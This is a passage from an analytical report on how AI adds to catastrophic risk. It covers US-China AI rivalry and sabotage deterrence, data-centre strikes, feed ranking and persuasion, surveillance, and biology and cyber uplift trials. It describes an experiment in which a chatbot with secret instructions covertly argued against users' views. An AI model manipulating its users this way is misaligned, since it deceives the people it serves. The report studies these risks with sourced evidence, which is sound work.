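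There are also reasons to doubt that chips would decide whether China attacks Taiwan. China buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan and would lose those too. Data centres would keep running on the chips they already have, so destroying the factories would slow American AI without stopping it. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the AI industry. Export controls might even lower the risk of war if they slow the development of weapons that China's neighbours fear. Their overall effect on the risk of war is therefore unclear.

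China has its own export controls. In 2020, it began requiring companies to get a licence to export personalised recommendation technology. This is milder than a ban, but if both countries trade less AI technology, each may learn less about the other's progress through ordinary business and have to rely more on spies.

### The argument for threatening sabotage

A government that fears losing the AI race could try to sabotage the state in the lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten to do this, and that the threat could help keep the peace. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

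*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the argument. According to the paper, a country with superintelligence might invent weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear arsenals no longer protected them. Rivals could not trust a promise not to use these weapons, and everyone would be in danger if the country lost control of its AI. But AI projects are easy to disrupt, since they depend on huge data centres, poorly guarded software and a fragile supply of chips. Rivals will therefore threaten any project that gets too close to superintelligence, and countries that expect sabotage should hold back.

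The sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation.

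Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a rival had crossed that line. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a model better at ordinary programming is also better at AI research, so progress would be gradual and have no obvious stopping point. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The essay calls this circular, because a country would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

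The essay also argues that sabotage would only cause delay. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects repeatedly but never stopped them. If a country expects superintelligence to decide its survival, a delay won't deter it, and its rival may turn to much broader attacks.

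Hendrycks and Khoja also quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The paper argues that a country that halts its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it might as well continue and hope that sabotage doesn't stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. They also say that vague red lines can work. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has shut down its power grid with a cyberattack. They argue that the danger of attacks based on bad intelligence comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM.

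This last reply is a fair defence of MAIM, but it makes the race look worse. Hendrycks and Khoja write that without cooperation, escalation between rational states would be "unavoidable", and that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war to falling hopelessly behind. They are too confident in this prediction, because they assume that leaders share their view of what superintelligence would do.

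### Fear of something that does not exist

States have gone to war over capabilities that their enemies did not have. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of its supposed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and afterwards found no stockpiles of such weapons. A government could likewise attack an AI project that was years from success or would never have succeeded.

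Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader counts domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and the consequences of a strike as a loss of 10. If a strike would halve the chance of domination, it looks worthwhile once the leader puts that chance above 20%:

*20% × ½ × 100 = 10*

The decision depends on the leader's estimate, whatever the true chance is. If sabotage would lower the chance by only a tenth, no estimate below 100% would justify it. A leader who could only delay a rival might therefore do nothing or look for a much more destructive option.

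According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 430* (2025), the RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in telling politicians how much AI might change the world, because it could help them prepare but could also frighten them into attacking.

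Leaders in China may not hold such beliefs. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the 2025 collection that China might be content to let American companies build it first, then copy their work and put it to better use. If so, China would have reason not to attack those companies.

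Nuclear weapons should also discourage an attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that even human-level AI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or reliably block a nuclear attack. If that is right, coming second would be much less dangerous than leaders might fear. The risk of nuclear retaliation would also make a strike far more dangerous for the attacker. In the invented example, if that risk raises the expected harm from a strike above 50, halving the chance of domination is never worth it.

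Fearon's view has some historical support. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq was a much weaker opponent. A preventive attack by the United States or China on the other's AI programme therefore seems unlikely, but a covert operation that escalates is easier to imagine.

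### Data centres in the Iran war

The first major attacks on data centres came in a war that was not about AI. The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf with drones, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). More than six months later, damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for completing repairs. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles.

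Mueller had expected something like this. He wrote in 2025 that countries at war over something else, such as Taiwan, might attack each other's AI industries to damage the enemy's economy or pressure its government.

The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. They also support the claim that damage only causes delay, because Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions. A company training the largest models might find moving harder, since it needs many thousands of the best chips in one place and few sites have spare capacity. Some countries may respond by building better-protected sites. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the United Arab Emirates is considering putting data centres underground. That would make them harder to destroy, but under MAIM it could also look like preparation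 for a bid to win the race.

As more companies and armies depend on a data centre, an enemy gains more by destroying it. An attack on a commercial data centre in a neutral country can also bring that country into the war. AI can therefore create new targets in a war that it did not help cause.

### Attention, money and talks

Rivalry over AI may also take resources away from other dangers, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest, but nobody has measured this effect. Most of the money going into AI comes from companies, which probably would not have spent it on pandemic preparedness instead. Government budgets and leaders' time are scarcer, and leaders who discuss chips at a summit have less time to discuss nuclear weapons or disease. Rivalry could do more harm by damaging trust, because countries that suspect each other of spying may share less information about a new virus, but it would be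 hard to show that AI caused the suspicion.

So far, the United States and China have also discussed AI with each other. Their negotiators talked about it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

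If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network on its own, a prompt warning through this channel might persuade China that the break-in was not an attack by the US government. But as of mid-November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would also do little to ease the fear that a rival is secretly pulling ahead, since a government trying to do so would not report it.

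A treaty limiting AI would address that fear more directly, but compliance would be hard to verify. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that inspectors can count missiles, whereas military and civilian AI are often identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look at a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable. Kreps suggests tracking computing power and electricity use, which outsiders can observe with less intrusion. This would at least reveal a very large project, but not its purpose.

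### Would they be rivals anyway?

The United States and China disagreed about Taiwan, trade and military power long before either worried about AI. Without AI, they would still have those disputes, and TSMC's chip factories would still be valuable, so AI does not account for the whole risk of a war between them.

AI could make an existing rivalry more dangerous by raising the stakes. A country can usually tolerate a rival with a somewhat larger navy because it expects to have time to catch up. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes the main danger as the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this has a reason to take risks it would not take in a trade dispute.

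AI also changes faster than states negotiate treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. AI companies release new models every few months, so an agreement on what today's systems are allowed to do could be out of date before states ratify it.

There is still little evidence for this reply. No country is publicly known to have attacked another mainly to stop its AI programme, and the data centres in the Gulf became targets in a war that had other causes. AI has probably added only modestly to the danger of a great-power war so far. That could change quickly if leaders in Washington or Beijing became convinced that coming second in AI meant permanent defeat, and the heads of AI companies already tell them that AGI is a few years away.

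Frelinger and Mueller recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing defences against an enemy's AI, so that a country could cope with losing the race. This would reduce the reward for attacking first and the fear of coming second, even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. A government can start building spare data centres and better defences without its rival's agreement.

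## Public information, persuasion and surveillance

Leaders' beliefs about AI can make war more likely, and AI also affects what everyone else believes. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue, social media feeds that spread falsehoods and hostility could leave countries less able to deal with pandemics, climate change and the threat of nuclear war.

For AI to contribute to catastrophic risk through public information, it has to change what people see, that has to change what they believe, and those beliefs have to change how well a country copes with a crisis. There is good evidence for the first step. The effect on beliefs is real but usually small, and the effect on a country's response is the hardest to measure.

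### How a feed chooses posts

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how X (formerly Twitter) fills its main feed, using code the company released in 2025. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others found by modelling the user's interests. It removes posts that are old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. Machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each post, and the software ranks the posts by these estimates and mixes in advertisements.

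Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with platform employees. The core of the score is usually a weighted sum:

*score = weight of a like × chance of a like + weight of a reply × chance of a reply + ...*

Twitter's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like when ranking posts, according to its documentation. In a hypothetical example, a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002, or about 0.15. A post insulting a politician, with a 1% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores about 0.55. The insult therefore ranks above the photo, even though the user is ten times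 less likely to like it.

A ranking system can come to promote posts that provoke anger without anyone at the company wanting it to. X released newer code in January 2026, in which a model based on its chatbot Grok ranks posts. The trade news site PPC Land reports that, according to the documentation, X removed "every single hand-engineered feature". The media researcher Gregor Wiedemann says in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the model has learned from users' reactions that anger keeps people on the platform. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the release seems to leave out the weights. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the code depends on something X did not publish.

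Platforms rank posts by engagement because it keeps users on the platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. They also saw 70% more untrustworthy content on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram, probably because the normal ranking included some checks on quality. Platforms can also adjust their ranking in other ways, as Facebook did in 2021 when it stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares.

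The best direct evidence that engagement ranking favours hostility comes from Twitter in February 2023. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users rated both sets without knowing which was which. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). They were also more hostile to the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked.

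### What happens when researchers change the feed

To find out whether the ranking changes people's opinions for more than a few minutes, researchers have to change what people see and measure their attitudes later.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw about 90% fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder.

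A much larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some promoted constructive posts, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

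These changes didn't make people noticeably better informed, and they had no detectable effect on support for political violence. Stray and colleagues also note that researchers disagree about whether disliking the other party makes people less committed to democracy. A feed could therefore make people angrier without much effect on how the country is governed.

The experiment may understate what a platform could achieve. It changed feeds on desktop computers only, whereas most people use social media on their phones. It also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently. If X rewarded calmer posts for everyone, people who post for a living would probably write more of them.

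*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the result that matters most for international crises. The study assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their attitudes to the war moved 0.12 standard deviations towards the Kremlin's position, and they gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime.

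Switching the ranking off had no such effect, probably because people had started following conservative activists while the ranked feed was on and kept following them afterwards. This could explain why earlier experiments that switched off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. Much of ranking's influence may come when people first use it, so those null results don't prove that it is harmless.

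The evidence for the shift in opinion comes from only about 1,200 people, however, and the ranking had no detectable effect on hostility between parties. Much more would also have to happen before a shift of a few points in opinion about Ukraine changed a decision on whether to send weapons, and it is unclear which decision would have made a wider war less likely.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Experiments on American volunteers can't show what happens where an army already backs hatred of a minority. In August 2017, Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. UN investigators considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

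Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) reports that UN investigators called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate. For most people in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet, so few had another online source to check rumours against. Euronews (2018) reported that Facebook users were still inciting hatred of the Rohingya a year after the killings began. Marzuki Darusman, the head of the UN mission, had gone further in March 2018, saying that social media played a "determining role" and had "substantively contributed" to the level of conflict, according to Time.

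Even so, nobody knows how many people would have died without Facebook. The army and the state had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before most people in Myanmar had internet access, and soldiers acting on orders did much of the killing. The mission wanted an independent and thorough examination of how people had used the platforms to incite violence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*.

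AI's role is even harder to isolate. Officers and activists wrote the posts, and many users would have seen them even in a chronological feed. Ranking by engagement plausibly spread them to more people, but the UN's findings concern Facebook as a whole. Myanmar is strong evidence that a social network can help people organise and justify mass killing in one country, but much weaker evidence about how much the choice of ranking matters. The death toll was also far below the 10 million deaths that would clearly count as a global catastrophe.

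### Chatbots that try to persuade

Language models write new arguments and answer objections better than most people, whereas recommenders can only choose among existing posts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations in which an AI model or a human tried to change someone's mind, mostly about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics and prepare for weeks.

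The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching, which let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a test with real money, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

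The models seem to be more persuasive than debaters because they write more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the models had to write as briefly and slowly as people, that number fell to about 12, and they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

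*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested on 3,160 American voters whether a company could quietly change the views of people who use its chatbot. The researchers built a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, it had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them.

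| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The shift of 1 point could easily be chance, though the more precise measure in standard deviations suggests a small real effect.

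Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to spend about 14 minutes discussing a subject the researchers chose. In ordinary use, the subject rarely comes up. The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to the home page.

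Rarity explains only part of the difference. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had worked as well as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been:

*0.51 × 0.36 = about 0.18 standard deviations*

The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. A remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets contains few of the facts that make AI persuasive, and its effect has time to fade before anyone measures it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

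A company that tries covert persuasion also risks losing users. People whose chatbot had the secret instructions were somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. If a company pushed harder, more users would notice. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. A model that nudged people on many subjects for years might have more success than this experiment suggests.

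People who can use persuasive AI openly are more likely to use it. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But voters can ignore text messages, just as people skip advertisements. Personal data may also help less than many people fear. Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that tailoring a message to its reader, or letting the reader argue back, made it much more persuasive than a single generic AI-written message.

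A small persuasive effect can still decide a close election, and elections can change who controls nuclear weapons or climate policy. AI persuasion would raise the risk of a catastrophe only if it favoured the more dangerous candidate and outweighed the other side's use of AI. This could happen in a given election, but that is no reason to expect worse leaders on average.

### From false beliefs to a worse pandemic

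Some researchers think fears about misinformation are overstated, chiefly because most people see little of it. Stray and colleagues cite several studies which found that exposure to misleading or untrustworthy material is relatively rare. One of these, Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher (2022), showed that people turned to trustworthy news outlets during the coronavirus pandemic. The people who see the most false stories may also already agree with them.

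This argument holds for outright falsehoods, but it leaves out the larger effect of misleading stories that fact-checkers don't flag. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined experiments on how stories affect people's willingness to get vaccinated with data on how many Americans saw each story. False stories that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view, but few people saw them, so they lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged stories lowered it by about 2.3 points, 46 times as much. Many of these were accurate reports in mainstream newspapers about rare deaths after vaccination, which left readers with the wrong idea of the risk.

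Among about 233 million American users, 2.3 percentage points would be over 5 million people. If one in 200 of them died because they weren't vaccinated (an invented rate), that would be more than 25,000 deaths. The estimate depends on a model, and people don't always do what they intend. It also includes every way those stories reached people, such as friends sharing them, so the ranking software accounts for only an unknown part of the effect.

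What people see on Facebook can affect how a disease spreads. In an experiment reported in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections*, Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) showed millions of Americans short videos in which doctors and nurses asked them to stay at home over Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. People in the counties with the most advertising travelled slightly less, and infections afterwards were 3.5% lower in the areas that received more of the campaign.

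In this case the platform reduced the harm, and humans wrote the message. But if twenty-second videos can lower infections by a few per cent, misleading posts that reach as many people could presumably raise them. An effect of that size would matter in a pandemic that killed millions, though it would rarely decide whether the pandemic became a global catastrophe. In a deadlier pandemic, people might be more frightened and more willing to get vaccinated, so misleading stories may not have the same effects as they did during Covid-19.

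The link to climate change is less direct, because a person's beliefs about the climate affect emissions mainly through government policy. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not measure how feeds affect climate policy, and any effect would be hard to separate from those of fuel prices, lobbying and party loyalty.

AI can also correct false beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI models reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review that Velez and colleagues cite. This is a large effect, but the trials were survey experiments, and committed conspiracy theorists might never start such a conversation outside a study. People may also be more open to an argument when they think it comes from a machine. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change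 Your Mind?*, participants who thought so were more receptive to the other side's case and less hostile towards its supporters.

AI models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. People can't reliably spot the false claims, so whether a model informs or misleads them depends largely on the companies that train it and the organisations that use it. During an outbreak, a health ministry with a good chatbot could answer millions of worried parents at once, but a government that wanted to hide the outbreak could use the same model to falsely reassure them.

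### Surveillance and lasting repression

A government doesn't have to persuade people if it can find and punish those who disagree. That used to take an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million, and relied on even more informers.

AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, which take about an hour to read, so reading everything that 16 million people said would take around two million full-time staff. At an assumed $1 per million words, a language model could do it for about $93 million a year, plus the cost of recording and transcribing the speech. The model would make many mistakes, but a government that mainly wants to frighten people may accept some wrongful arrests. Facial recognition can similarly automate the monitoring of camera footage, and neither task requires AI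 that matches humans at everything.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research by Steven Feldstein that found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, under governments ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. These tools remove one of the practical limits on governments that want to be repressive, though having them does not make a government repressive.

Some people fear that AI could make repression permanent. Uprisings depend on people finding out that others share their anger and agreeing when to act, and good surveillance could catch them at that stage. Dictators have also needed large numbers of police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. A regime that replaced most of them with software would depend on fewer people who could turn against it.

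Dictatorships also fall because generals stage coups, rulers die without a clear successor, economies collapse or armies lose wars, and watching the public does little to prevent these events. AI can help a ruler spy on the generals too, but whoever runs the system becomes a new threat. Even a regime that survived all this would control only one country, while an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense would require repression to cover most of the world and last indefinitely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that AI surveillance raises the possibility of such a regime, without saying how likely it is. Present systems make repression easier and probably help some governments stay in power longer, but no existing regime is close to being both worldwide and impossible to remove.

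## Biological and cyber attacks made easier by AI

Small groups, like governments, could use AI in place of a large staff. A terrorist group that wants to make a virus, or a gang that wants to break into a hospital's network, usually has too few people with the right skills. If AI supplies some of the missing skill, more people could carry out attacks that used to require experts.

### Measuring uplift

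Researchers call this effect "uplift", meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they had before. To measure it, they usually divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other only the internet, since an attacker without a chatbot would still have a search engine. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

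In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little or no laboratory experience, with and without AI, on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The same result can sound larger or smaller depending on the measure. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, which more than tripled it. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

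### AI models against virologists

That study included the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about fixing practical problems with experiments and leaves out openly hazardous material. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Novices with AI also did well on the test, scoring 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts without AI. The experts' score looks low partly because of the format. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a correct answer has to identify which are true. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right on a question with four statements, and a 1 in 1,024 chance on a question with ten.

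The comparison with experts probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. Only ten novices did the written tests. On a separate virology design task, the groups with and without AI both received a published paper that explained the key method, and AI gave no advantage (53% with it, 58% without). This suggests that much of AI's benefit came from finding the right information, although mistakes in running that task make its result less reliable.

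Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but there is less reason to block a question about a failed experiment than a request for help making a weapon.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of practical ability, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), produced a much weaker result. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, had access to a laboratory for eight weeks. They worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off.

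Before seeing the results, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted how many people would finish the three core tasks:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to finish the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Finished the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people finished the core tasks with AI, and five finished them without it. However, more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

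The trial is good evidence that AI models in mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people finished the core tasks. With that few finishers, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

### Why a high score may not become practical ability

Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples clean or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Tests of AI models also often leave out these practical skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent model's results on the virology test only for questions without images, which excludes 172 of the 279 questions.

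Novices also have trouble recognising a bad answer. In one task, the models often suggested the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

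Some of the problem may be that people don't yet know how to use AI well. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photo of their work. In the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, while novices using AI scored 25%. Better software or more practice might close that gap. But the people who used AI most in the laboratory did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, so using it more is probably not enough.

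In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so they did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain anything in secret. They also practised the steps separately instead of carrying out a whole project.

### Newer models and help for experts

The results are already old, since four leading models came out while the trial was running. Trials this long can't keep up with every release, so METR proposes running large ones about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so AI companies could afford two a year but would find them hard to organise. No public laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested the models of late 2026 yet.

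Written exercises suggest that newer models give more help to people who already know biology. In Anthropic's 2026 safety tests, biologists with doctorates planned how to handle the technical challenges of a hypothetical catastrophic scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable. No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps such experts in the laboratory, although they are the people most likely to succeed.

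Experts can also use biological design tools, which learn from data such as protein structures or genetic sequences, whereas chatbots learn mostly from text and answer questions in words. Design tools propose new molecules, which makes them useful for developing medicines and vaccines. Users have usually needed programming skills and a good knowledge of biology to run these tools and interpret the results.

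AI agents blur this division between chatbots for novices and design tools for experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can operate design tools for novices and help experts generate and test far more designs. Agents might also help people remove a tool's safeguards or build new tools for harmful purposes. This is all plausible, but a design is only a prediction until someone makes it and tests whether it works, and the 2025 trial showed how hard even routine laboratory work is for beginners.

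### The rise in cyberattacks

Hackers face fewer of these obstacles. They work entirely on computers, and an AI agent learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked, so it can try again thousands of times.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers take software that security teams built to test their own defences and connect it to a cheap language model, often an older one that anyone can download. The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, a person chose the target and gave very basic instructions, and an AI agent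 found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

One such tool, ARTEX, shows how fast this software can spread. Attackers were misusing it within weeks of its release in July 2026. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a count from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate security testers rather than attackers.

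Japan has better numbers on the victims, because companies there must report leaks of personal data within days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) gives fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (Xinhua, 2026) gives 303 in September. *Double Trouble* gives 830 in the first 16 days of October, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October.

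The number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports, because one break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. Investigators also haven't established how many of the Japanese attacks involved AI. However, the timing fits the British account, and better reporting alone can't easily explain a fivefold rise in a month.

On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI did not identify the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency described mass casualties or a long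 loss of essential services. Together with the British and Japanese reports, the warnings make it very likely that AI has increased the number of attacks, but they provide little evidence about whether it has made the worst attacks more severe.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

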